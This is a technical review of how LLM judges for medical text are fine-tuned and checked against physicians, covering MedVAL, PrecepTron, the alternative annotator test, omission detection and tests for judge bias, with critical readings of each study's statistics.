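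Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power, so most teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights has 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by *r* and the other *r* by 4,096. With *r* = 8, the two grids have 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% of the original.

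Fine-tuning can only teach an evaluator distinctions that the scores contain. Borisov and colleagues had a judge rate the completeness of one summary on several scales, and it gave 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7, and 4 out of 10. They think fine-tuning could reduce this inconsistency but would need examples that clearly show how each score differs from the next, which are hard to collect. If physicians can't agree whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4, the model can't learn a consistent difference between the two from their scores.

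Each preference pair contains two responses to the same input and a label marking the better one. *RewardDS* (2025) trained a judge of medical answers on such pairs, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one people would choose. It used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). A gap of 1 therefore means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and *RewardDS* treated any smaller gap as a tie.

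Croxford and colleagues used pairs differently, with two sets of scores for one summary instead of two summaries. The "chosen" set was the physicians' median, and the "rejected" set was the same with every score one point higher, to discourage leniency. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β × [ log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

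Here p is the probability the model gives a response, p₀ is the probability it gave that response before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the chosen scores become more likely relative to the rejected ones.

The table shows how each stage affected agreement with the physicians on 40 test summaries. The last column is the median difference between the judge's scores and the physicians', so a negative number means the judge was too harsh.

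| Judge | Training | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.332 | 0.151 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Expert scores | 0.356 | −0.047 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Expert scores, then pairs | 0.560 | 0.350 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | None | 0.733 | 0.429 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | Expert scores | 0.740 | 0.440 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | Expert scores, then pairs | 0.746 | 0.459 | +1 |
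| o3-mini | None; five examples in the prompt | 0.818 | 0.677 | 0 |

Expert scores alone barely improved Llama's correlation and made its scores far too low. The correlation used here ignores a constant offset, so a judge that always scored two points too low could still correlate well. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that penalizes such an offset, fell below zero.

Nearly all of Llama's gain came during training on the preference pairs. This is strange because the pairs should have lowered scores, but scores rose. Something other than added strictness probably helped, perhaps the different LoRA settings in the two stages. Mixtral was too lenient at the start and remained so after 24 hours of training on the expert scores and 60 hours on the pairs.

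Developers of general-purpose judges now mostly use reinforcement learning, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). The judge reasons about two answers and is rewarded if its verdict matches the label. The reward doesn't use any explanation that came with the label, such as "B misses the drug interaction", which in medicine may be the most useful thing an expert wrote. Reinforcement learning alone also seems to work poorly, since *JudgePanel* (2026) found that judges trained only that way did worse than judges of similar size trained on example judgements.

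In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model does most of the labelling instead of experts, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate it. Labels then cost cents instead of dollars, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If GPT-4o labelled the judge's training examples and also writes the summaries, both models may miss the same errors, even if the judge began as a Llama model.

### How MedVAL makes its training data

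The best-documented medical example of distillation is MedVAL, a method from Stanford that needs no physician labels for training. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to check whether a medical text, such as a summary of a report, is consistent with its source.

It starts with planted errors. A generator model takes an input and produces a clean output (or uses an existing reference), then a corrupted one. A random draw decides how serious the corruption should be, on a scale that physicians helped to define:

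| Planted level (δ) | Risk | What the generator has to write | What a reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing that conflicts with the input in a clinically meaningful way | No review needed |
| 0.33 | Low | Subtle inconsistencies, unlikely to influence a decision | Review optional |
| 0.67 | Moderate | Inconsistencies that could plausibly affect a decision | Review required |
| 1 | High | Errors likely to compromise patient safety if uncorrected | Rewrite required |

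The first two levels count as safe and the other two as unsafe.

Next, a grader model reads the input with each output and estimates the level of error, without being shown what the generator was told to plant. In the main experiments, GPT-4o was both the generator and the grader, so the estimate is less independent than it seems.

MedVAL then measures how well the grades fit the plan. If *a* is the grade for the clean output and *b* the grade for the corrupted one, the consistency score is

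1 − [ a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)² ] / 6

The first term is zero when the clean output gets a grade of 0, the second when the corrupted output gets the planted level, and the third when the gap between the two grades equals the planted level. Dividing by 6 keeps the score between 0 and 1, because the bracket is at most 6 (when δ = 1, a = 1 and b = 0). MedVAL keeps examples that score at least 0.9.

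Suppose the generator plants a moderate error, so δ = 0.67. The grader gives the clean output 0 and the corrupted one 0.33, which is one level too low. The bracket is 0² + (−0.34)² + (−0.34)² = 0.231, and the score is 1 − 0.231/6, or about 0.96. This is well above the cut-off, so the example stays in the training set. If the grader had missed the error and given the corrupted output 0, the score would have been 0.85, and MedVAL would have dropped the example. So when the clean output gets a 0, the filter keeps the example if the corrupted output's grade is off by one level, but not if it is off by two.

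A one-level difference matters here because it separates safe from unsafe. The student model learns the grader's level rather than the planted one, so this example teaches it that an output with a moderate error is low risk. A low-risk error that the grader missed also scores 0.96 and goes into training as an error-free text. The grader may sometimes be right, since generators don't always plant an error as serious as the one requested, but the formula gives the same score whether the error was mild or the grade was lenient.

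The filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples. Aali and colleagues used those 1,131 to fine-tune five models. They trained three small open models with LoRA, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Most of the benefit for the open models came from having GPT-4o as a teacher. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had an F1 of 42.8% at assigning one of the four levels. Training on all 2,000 examples raised it to 51.1%, and training on the filtered set raised it to 52.7%. When the model generated and graded its own examples, it reached only 43.3%, even with the filter. The filter mattered more for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which reached 33.4% without it and 42.9% with it.

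### What the MedVAL test found

For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, including answering questions about medicines, summarising radiology reports and translating hospital notes into Spanish. On the simpler question of whether an output was safe or unsafe, the average F1 of the five models rose from 66% to 83%. The separate results look rather different from the average:

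| Model | F1, before → after | Sensitivity, before → after | Specificity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.153 → 0.809 | 0.086 → 0.919 | 0.960 → 0.560 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.688 → 0.804 | 0.670 → 0.788 | 0.651 → 0.786 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.800 → 0.823 | 0.858 → 0.839 | 0.643 → 0.752 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.809 → 0.855 | 0.784 → 0.848 | 0.807 → 0.831 |
| GPT-4o | 0.858 → 0.849 | 0.835 → 0.792 | 0.861 → 0.906 |

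Llama 3.2 3B accounts for nearly four-fifths of the average gain. Without it, the average rises only from 79% to 83%. This model flagged almost nothing before training, and afterwards it flagged most unsafe outputs and 44% of safe ones.

Flagging too many outputs lowers F1 less when unsafe outputs are common. The accuracy figures imply that about 56% of the test outputs were unsafe, so a judge that flagged every output would have an F1 of 0.71, higher than the five models' average before training.

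Qwen3-4B is the more interesting case, because Aali and colleagues released the trained version for others to use. Out of 100 safe outputs it now flags about 25 instead of 36, and out of 100 unsafe ones it misses 16 instead of 14. That is a modest improvement overall, bought with slightly more missed errors, and whether a hospital should want it depends on how it uses the flags. (A later section works out what these error rates mean for reviewers' workload.)

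GPT-4o did not improve on this measure. It flagged outputs less often, and its share of missed unsafe outputs rose from about 17% to 21%. The 8% improvement that the abstract reports for GPT-4o with MedVAL is on the four-level task, where its F1 rose from 54.5% to 58.7%. The gains for the larger proprietary models were not statistically significant.

The small models' results still reasonably support the method. On the four-level task, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 52.7%, close to the untrained GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and a hospital can run it on a consumer graphics card. It also beat MedGemma 27B, a far larger model with medical training, which scored 48.2%. Medical knowledge alone does not make a model good at grading medical text. OpenBioLLM, another medical model, failed to detect omissions in a test that the next section describes.

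A bigger concern is that the models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o-style mistakes, because the test outputs also contained errors planted with the same four instructions as the training data. Aali and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the physicians graded whatever errors they saw, that many outputs also contained natural errors, and that gains appeared on tasks absent from training. These points help, but they don't separate planted errors from natural ones. Nearly half of the errors that physicians found were fabricated claims and only 14% were omissions, so the judge could be much less useful than the averages suggest for an application that mostly leaves things out. A hospital can check this by having experts score a few hundred of its own application's outputs with no planted errors.

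The paper's boldest claim is that GPT-4o was "statistically non-inferior to a single human expert". This is based on 90 outputs, 15 from each task, that more than one physician had graded. The researchers used the majority grade as the reference and compared the model's F1 with that of one physician picked at random. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference stayed above −0.05, which met their criterion for non-inferiority.

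The comparison favored the physician in one way, because the physician's own grade had helped form the majority. But F1 averages over all the risk levels, so a margin of 0.05 on that average doesn't limit how many dangerous errors the model can miss. If the 90 outputs resembled the rest, about 50 were unsafe, and a judge that caught 80% of those could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Two of the tasks also had only two physicians, who can't form a majority when they disagree. The result is encouraging for GPT-4o on this mixture of tasks, but it isn't evidence about the small models, which were not part of the comparison.

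### Training on a few scored cases

Buckley and colleagues trained their evaluator, PrecepTron, on very few physician scores. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B with LoRA, using 2 to 46 cases for each of five clinical reasoning tasks. One case can have many answers, so the task with only two cases still had 93 scored responses. The model runs on a single 80 GB graphics card.

Agreement with the physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on every task. On diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it rose from 82% to 92%, matching the physicians' agreement with one another. GPT-5, the best of the prompted frontier models on that task, reached 87%. On the task with the most demanding rubric, which awards up to 19 points, agreement rose from 46% to 61%, compared with 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 30% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

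The frontier judges were generally inconsistent. Claude was the harshest of the three on the diagnostic puzzles and the most lenient on emergency cases, so a team couldn't correct its scores by adding a fixed number of points. The study's strongest argument for fine-tuning is probably that a small model trained on a few dozen local scores gave more even results across tasks than any of the large ones.

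Good applications get mostly high scores, so a model trained on such data can do well by always predicting a high score. Buckley and colleagues therefore repeated examples with rarer scores until the training data were balanced. When they skipped this step on one task, accuracy stayed about the same but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51. An evaluator meant to catch rare unsafe outputs is especially vulnerable to this failure. Even with balancing, kappa on the emergency cases fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after fine-tuning, while agreement rose.

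Buckley and colleagues also conclude that prompting can't match fine-tuning, which goes further than their experiment supports. They tried better prompts only on Qwen3-32B, where five scored examples lowered agreement on one task from 76% to 67%, and an automatic prompt optimiser lowered it on another from 72% to 63%. They gave GPT-5, Claude and Gemini only the published rubric, without the scored cases that PrecepTron had, and newer versions of GPT and Claude were in use by June 2026. Examples don't always help a strong model. In Croxford and colleagues' study, five of them raised o3-mini's correlation with the physicians from 0.803 to 0.818 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.730 to 0.698. Buckley and colleagues' study shows that fine-tuning beat prompting for one mid-sized open model, which is the choice a hospital faces if its data has to stay on site.

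PrecepTron also learns the grading habits of the physicians who trained it. In one borderline case it gave full marks to a doubtful diagnosis, perhaps because the original grader had been lenient. Buckley and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use this tendency by retraining the model on a small set of scores from its own doctors, or on specialists' scores instead of generalists'. But a model trained on a careless panel's scores will repeat the panel's mistakes quickly and very consistently.

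### Do trained judges work outside their training task?

In 2024, fine-tuned evaluators mostly did not perform well outside the kind of task they were trained on. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu et al., 2024) tested four open judges that other researchers had fine-tuned from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. One of them, Prometheus, was trained to score single answers. On its own test, its scores correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But when it had to choose the better of two answers from another judge's test, it was right only 25% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4. Its accuracy rose to 54% when it scored the two answers separately and the scores were then compared.

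The judges had also largely stopped following instructions. Telling two of them to assess a particular quality, such as factual accuracy, barely changed their results. On pairs where the wrong answer was more polished, the four judges chose correctly only 17% to 47% of the time, worse than chance. This would be a serious flaw in a medical evaluator. Huang and colleagues then trained DeBERTa, a much smaller and older kind of model that only assigns labels, and it did nearly as well as the judges on most of their own test sets. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one narrow task.

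Those judges and their underlying models are out of date, and evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) included Prometheus 2, the successor to Prometheus, and still considers most specialised judges too limited for general use. *JudgePanel* found that judge-trained models, including some with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat ordinary models across four benchmarks. But its own compact judge had the best average rank on those benchmarks, even before any adaptation to their subject matter, so judge training doesn't have to make a model narrow.

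Large judges may generalize less well than small ones after fine-tuning. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that fine-tuning improved small judges both on data like their training set and on data from elsewhere. A 70-billion-parameter judge improved on data like its training set but got worse on data from elsewhere, plausibly because a strong model has more general ability to lose. GPT-4o's results in the MedVAL test only partly fit that pattern, since its sensitivity fell but its four-level scores rose slightly on all three tasks it had not trained on.

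Medical evaluators have transferred to new tasks better than Huang and colleagues' results would suggest, but not reliably. Aali and colleagues report an average improvement of 84% on MedVAL's three unseen tasks, but this figure averages relative gains, including those of the weakest model, which more than doubled its very low scores. The released Qwen3-4B improved on two of the three tasks, but its F1 fell from 0.552 to 0.490 on the third, notes written from doctor-patient conversations. All three tasks also used the same four risk levels as the training data, so they did not test whether the models could make a new kind of judgement. Croxford and colleagues tested their Mixtral judge with a new rubric, for lists of patients' diagnoses. Its correlation with the experts was 0.596 before fine-tuning and 0.666 after, a larger gain than on the task it was trained for. But the test had only 31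 summaries, and o3-mini reached 0.710 without fine-tuning.

Small models that haven't been fine-tuned can also be good at one kind of evaluation and worse at another. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 of them. Phi-4 was the best at marking answers right or wrong but ranked ninth at rating the quality of conversations. Some of the weaknesses that seem to come from fine-tuning may therefore be ordinary limits of small models.

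No one appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment with the best current models on both sides. Its finding now holds only in a weaker form. Fine-tuning no longer routinely ruins a judge for other tasks, but a gain on one task is poor evidence of a gain on the next. This means a hospital needs to approve a fine-tuned evaluator for one task and one rubric. If the evaluator has learned to find unsupported claims in polyp summaries, the hospital needs a fresh set of expert scores before using it to look for missing allergies in discharge letters, or even for unsupported claims in another department's letters.

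## Checking the evaluator against the experts

A team needs to know how closely its evaluator's scores match those of its own experts, whether it trains the evaluator or prompts an existing model. Few published studies check this thoroughly. Of the 49 medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 used no human experts, and 36 did not test the LLM judge for bias. None tested whether the judge treated severe errors as worse than minor ones.

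A reasonable check has five steps:

1. Set aside expert-scored outputs that nobody has used to train the judge or write its prompt.
2. Compare the judge with the experts on each criterion separately.
3. Compare the result with the experts' agreement with one another.
4. Read every dangerous output that the judge passed.
5. Test whether the judge's scores depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's length or the model that wrote it.

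### Held-out outputs and separate criteria

It's easy to contaminate the held-out set by accident. If the application generated four summaries of one patient's record and the team tuned the judge on three of them, the fourth is not a fair test. Bokov and colleagues avoided this in their study of AI-written second opinions by splitting the data by case, with all the physicians' ratings of a case in the same group. They tuned their judge on 80 cases and kept 30 for checking. They also tuned a separate short instruction for each criterion, since a judge may match physicians' ratings on factual completeness but not on safety. A team that rewrites the prompt after seeing the held-out results needs new outputs for the next check.

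Comparing only overall scores can hide errors that cancel out. In the Rwandan study, Claude Opus 4.1 looked close to the clinicians when Williams and colleagues combined all eleven criteria. But it was too lenient on some criteria and too harsh on others, so it matched the clinicians on only four. Google's medical model MedGemma matched on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none.

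Even those matches are weaker than they sound. Williams and colleagues counted a match if the judge's average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average on a five-point scale. A judge could meet that standard while giving its high scores to the wrong answers. Agreement on individual answers was low, with an average kappa of 0.22 between an LLM judge and a clinician. (When the researchers ran the same judge again, its kappa with itself was 0.90, so the judges were very consistent in disagreeing with the clinicians.)

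The team has to measure the judge's performance on dangerous outputs separately, which means adding extra ones to the held-out set, preferably real failures from earlier versions of the application. If the judge catches 54 of 60 dangerous outputs, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%, so it might miss one in five. Reading the six misses is often more useful than calculating the percentage. If five of them involve drug interactions, the judge shouldn't be the only check on that topic. Agreement and precision will differ in ordinary use, where dangerous outputs are rarer than in this sample.

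### Comparing the judge with a single expert

A judge's agreement with experts means little until the team knows how well the experts agree with each other, and the team should measure both in the same way. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine LLM judges mark short answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority verdict. These figures don't show that the judge outperformed the physicians, because the first measures agreement between two individuals and the second measures agreement with a majority.

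But the majority verdict of ten physicians is less noisy than one physician's verdict, so it is easier to agree with. Philipp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine. The physicians then scored 0.71, slightly higher than the judge. The difference is well within the margin of error, so this is good evidence that the best judge was about as reliable as one physician at this task. The other judges did worse. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.62, and the small model Qwen3-4B scored only 0.44 without the training that MedVAL's developers gave the version they released. A vote among the best combination of five judges raised kappa from 0.694 to 0.695.

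Kappa also doesn't show how often raters abstained, which they could do if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The LLM judges Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did. A team therefore can't count on a judge to abstain when it lacks expertise, even if the prompt gives it that option.

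A more widely cited comparison is weaker. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 benchmarks for medical tasks, used a jury of three LLMs to score free-text answers. The jury's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' scores, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians, and the researchers concluded that the jury was a valid stand-in for clinicians. But the comparison covered only 56 outputs, and the jury's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.69. BERTScore, a much simpler program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, reached 0.44, so by the same reasoning it would be a valid stand-in too.

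The average also combines opposite results on two kinds of text. Agreement was higher for the jury than for the clinicians on 25 answers to medical questions (0.63 against 0.52), but lower on 31 clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46). Bedi and colleagues rescaled every rater's scores to the same average and spread before calculating agreement. That is sensible for ranking models, but it means that scoring every answer two points too high would not have lowered the jury's agreement.

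### The alternative annotator test

These statistics measure agreement but don't determine how much is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes deciding by testing whether the judge represents a group of experts about as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three experts, who usually have to score the same 50 to 100 outputs.

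Suppose physicians A, B and C and an LLM judge each rate outputs as safe or unsafe. The test first leaves out C and checks whether C or the judge agrees better with A and B. Here are four of the outputs:

| Output | A and B | C | Judge | Closer to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe, safe | Safe | Safe | Tie |
| 2 | Unsafe, unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Judge |
| 3 | Unsafe, unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | C |
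| 4 | Safe, unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Tie |

Suppose that over 100 outputs the judge is closer 6 times, C is closer 10 times, and they tie 84 times. A tie counts for both, so the judge does at least as well as C on 90% of outputs, and C does at least as well as the judge on 94%. The judge is slightly worse but much cheaper, so the test includes an allowance for it, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.

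The judge wins against C if its disadvantage is significantly smaller than ε. The disadvantage here is 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04, with a standard error of 0.04, so t = (0.04 − 0.20) / 0.04 = −4. A result that low would be very unlikely if the true disadvantage were 0.2 or more, so the judge wins. The team then repeats the comparison leaving out A and then B, and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes overall if it wins against at least half of the experts, here two of the three.

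The test gives a clear result and takes little expert time, but the result depends heavily on ε. With no allowance, the judge in the example would lose to C. When Calderon and colleagues tried different values of ε with four models, almost every judge failed when ε was below 0.05 and almost every judge passed when it was above 0.3. They allow any value the user can justify, and they list the consequences of a wrong judgement as one possible reason. An allowance of 0.2 seems difficult to justify for a hard gate.

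Rare failures are a worse problem, because a judge can miss all of them and still pass the standard test. If three physicians agree completely on 100 outputs, of which 5 are unsafe, a judge that never flags anything still does at least as well as each physician on 95. Its disadvantage is 0.05, so it easily beats all three and passes with a perfect record.

The experiments had a similar case, in which people gave the top score 89% of the time for one quality of news summaries. Only Mistral 7B passed. This small model also gave mostly top scores, but its scores for the summaries as a whole barely correlated with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases. If safe and unsafe outputs each carried half the total weight, the judge that flags nothing would have a disadvantage of 0.5 and would fail.

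The test is also easier to pass against careless experts, so users should report how well the experts agreed. A hospital with only one specialist in a disease can use a variant that compares how well the judge and a less qualified doctor agree with that specialist. Each criterion needs its own test. When the models assessed images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

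### Judging whether an answer leaves something out

Omissions are hard for patients to notice, because nothing in the answer shows that a warning is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can find them. It used 1,281 HealthBench conversations and 540 answers from MedExpert, a dataset in which clinicians marked omissions in answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. The judges were GPT-5 Mini, the general-purpose open model Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model with extra medical training. Each used a three-point scale, a more detailed five-point scale and a checklist for each question.

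The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen complete answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers using these scores, clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they chose which answers to read at random.

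Some of the same judges had respectable F1 scores, because F1 depends on where the team sets the cut-off for flagging an answer. Suppose a judge gives three incomplete answers 2, 3 and 4 points, and three complete ones 3, 4 and 5. The complete answer scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

| Flag answers that score | Incomplete answers caught | Complete answers flagged | F1 | AUC |
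|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 or less | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 or less | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

F1 rises by half although the judge's scores haven't changed. Much the same happened when DeLucia and colleagues added scored examples to the prompt and told the judges to look for gaps. On HealthBench, Llama's F1 with the five-point scale rose from 0.42 to 0.75, while its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. Llama flagged many more answers but was no better at telling which ones were incomplete. Because 77% of the answers were incomplete, a judge that flagged all of them would have had an F1 of 0.87.

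After the switch to the three-point scale, Llama's F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.61 and its AUC from 0.53 to 0.63, so part of the F1 gain was probably real. GPT-5 Mini's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58 after the same switch. The researchers' statement that AUC stayed flat in every case is therefore not quite right.

OpenBioLLM's medical training gave it no advantage over Llama. Its AUC was lower in every comparable HealthBench test, and both models were close to chance on MedExpert. One explanation is that medical training adds factual knowledge, but this task depends on judging which missing facts matter to a particular patient.

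DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. When a judge and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in 24.6% of cases, partly matched in 45.2%, and were entirely different in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, for example, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Developers who use the judge's comments to improve the application may therefore add what the judge flagged and leave out what the clinician thought essential.

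When the judges' verdicts differed from the clinician's, the judges had usually either flagged something the clinician thought optional or not mentioned the clinician's concern. Adding examples to the prompt helped the judges identify more omissions, but they often rated them as minor.

The study has weaknesses. Clinicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them, so the "clinician" verdicts there are partly a model's. GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, although it was also one of the judges. The main analysis also doesn't compare the judges with a second clinician, who might well have listed different omissions too. GPT-4.1's role can't explain the poor results, however, because the judges did even worse on MedExpert, where clinicians marked the omissions themselves. The judges were off-the-shelf models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may be out of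 date, but a team should assume that its judge is bad at finding omissions until its own test shows otherwise.

### Tests for bias

Li and colleagues proposed MedJUDGE to address the gaps they found. It ties the amount of checking to the clinical risk. Low-risk uses include research and teaching. Moderate-risk uses, such as checking summaries of records, require a person to verify the result. Uses that can directly influence care, such as triage, are high-risk. For these, Li and colleagues recommend judges from several model families, experts from several institutions, an outside audit of the bias tests and continuous monitoring.

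MedJUDGE also suggests pass marks for three basic tests. A judge's scores should vary by less than 5% when either the order of the answers or the scoring scale changes. The correlation between score and answer length should be below 0.2 among answers of similar quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no clinical data support these numbers, so they are better used as warning signs than as proof that a judge is fair. The tests take little work to run, and most need no new expert scores.

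The LLM judges in the Rwandan study tended to rate longer answers higher, despite instructions to ignore length. Each increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 3.38 for Gemini, 2.57 for Claude, and 1.20 for both GPT-5 and the clinicians. Longer answers may contain more useful advice, so a fair test compares an answer with a padded version that has the same content. Most of the judges also scored answers with irrelevant material too highly.

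**Order.** In head-to-head comparisons, a team should show the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge scores several answers in one prompt, as it did in the German study, the team should vary the order of those answers too.

Four of the five German judges that also wrote answers rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. GPT-5.5 showed a similar preference in Real-POCQi. But the German figures could reflect general leniency rather than favouritism, because a judge that rates its own answers 12 points higher than other judges do may rate every model's answers 12 points higher. To tell the difference, a team can calculate the same gap for answers by unrelated models and subtract it from the gap for the judge's own answers.

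**Language.** Williams and colleagues compared the judges' scores with the clinicians' in English and in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. The gap between judge and clinician was wider in Kinyarwanda than in English by 0.24 points on the five-point scale for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. For GPT-OSS, it was unexpectedly 0.13 points narrower. These estimates are rough because only 108 responses were in Kinyarwanda, but a hospital whose patients write in several languages needs expert scores in each of them.

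**Patient group.** The team can change only a patient's sex, age or ethnicity in a case and see whether the judge's score for the same answer changes. It should change only if the detail is medically relevant. This tests the judge's own bias, not its ability to detect bias in the application. In Rwanda, the judges did not detect such bias, since they gave almost every response a perfect score on that criterion. This is difficult partly because one answer rarely reveals unequal treatment. Giving the application both versions of the case and comparing its answers is more reliable.

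Li and colleagues, a different team that reviewed 134 medical studies, also list a tendency to overvalue fluent writing with weak reasoning. This bias is harder to test for, and planting an error in a well-written answer is probably the best way to look for it.

### Errors that the judge and the application share

A judge that uses the same model as the application may have the same knowledge gaps, so if the application recommends an outdated dose, the judge may approve it. The risk is common, since 36 of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review used a GPT model as a judge, and 27 of those 36 used only GPT judges.

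The review argues that agreement statistics can't distinguish accurate evaluation from shared ignorance, which is certainly true of agreement between LLMs. Experts can reveal a shared error, but only if the held-out set contains the application's own mistakes and the experts look for them before seeing the judge's comments. Suppose the set contains 100 errors, 80 from other models and 20 from the application under test. If the judge catches 78 of the other models' errors and 8 of the application's, its overall sensitivity is 86%, but its sensitivity to the application's errors is only 40%. Sets of planted errors have the same weakness.

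MedJUDGE recommends choosing a judge from a different model family. This is a sensible and easy precaution, but its protection is limited. The five judges in the Rwandan study came from three developers, yet their average kappa was 0.53 with one another and only 0.22 with the clinicians. All five also missed the demographic bias. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so a panel of them can still agree on the same mistake.

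Shared errors can also become more common. If developers fix whatever the judge flags, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones it can't detect, and its sensitivity will fall even though its prompt and weights haven't changed.

### Why the studies disagree

The second review, of 134 studies, concludes that LLM judges often show moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that agreement varies substantially between tasks. The MedJUDGE review reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges mix different statistics, so the exact numbers mean little, but the downward trend is plausible, and the individual studies help to explain it.

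*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had a jury of ten LLMs check whether summaries of patient records contained particular facts. The jury's kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician.

| Study | What the judge decided | What it could check against | Judge and experts | Among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* | Whether a listed fact is present | The listed fact | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.67 |
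| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer is correct | Apparently a reference answer | Kappa 0.69 | Kappa 0.71 |
| Bedi and colleagues | General quality of notes and answers | A rubric | Correlation 0.47 | Correlation 0.43 |
| Williams and colleagues | Eleven general qualities | A rubric | Kappa 0.22 | Kappa 0.32 |
| DeLucia and colleagues | Whether anything important is missing | A rubric or checklist | AUC 0.49–0.66 | Not compared |

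A reference answer is one possible explanation. The physicians in the German study saw the approved answer beside each response, and the judges seem to have had it too. If so, much of the judges' task was deciding whether two short texts meant the same thing, which LLMs do well. But a reference answer isn't essential. In Croxford and colleagues' study, o3-mini had only the patient's notes, the rubric and some scored examples, and its correlation with the physicians was still 0.818. Having some reliable text to check the output against may matter more, whether that is a reference answer or the patient's record.

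Narrow criteria worked better than vague ones in Farrow and colleagues' experiments. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to users with psychosis, suggests that a ten-point scale and criteria that were too broad may explain why earlier work on mental health found very little agreement. Williams and colleagues similarly note that HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 did about as well as physicians, uses yes-or-no questions about specific content, while their own rubric used scores from 1 to 5 for general qualities.

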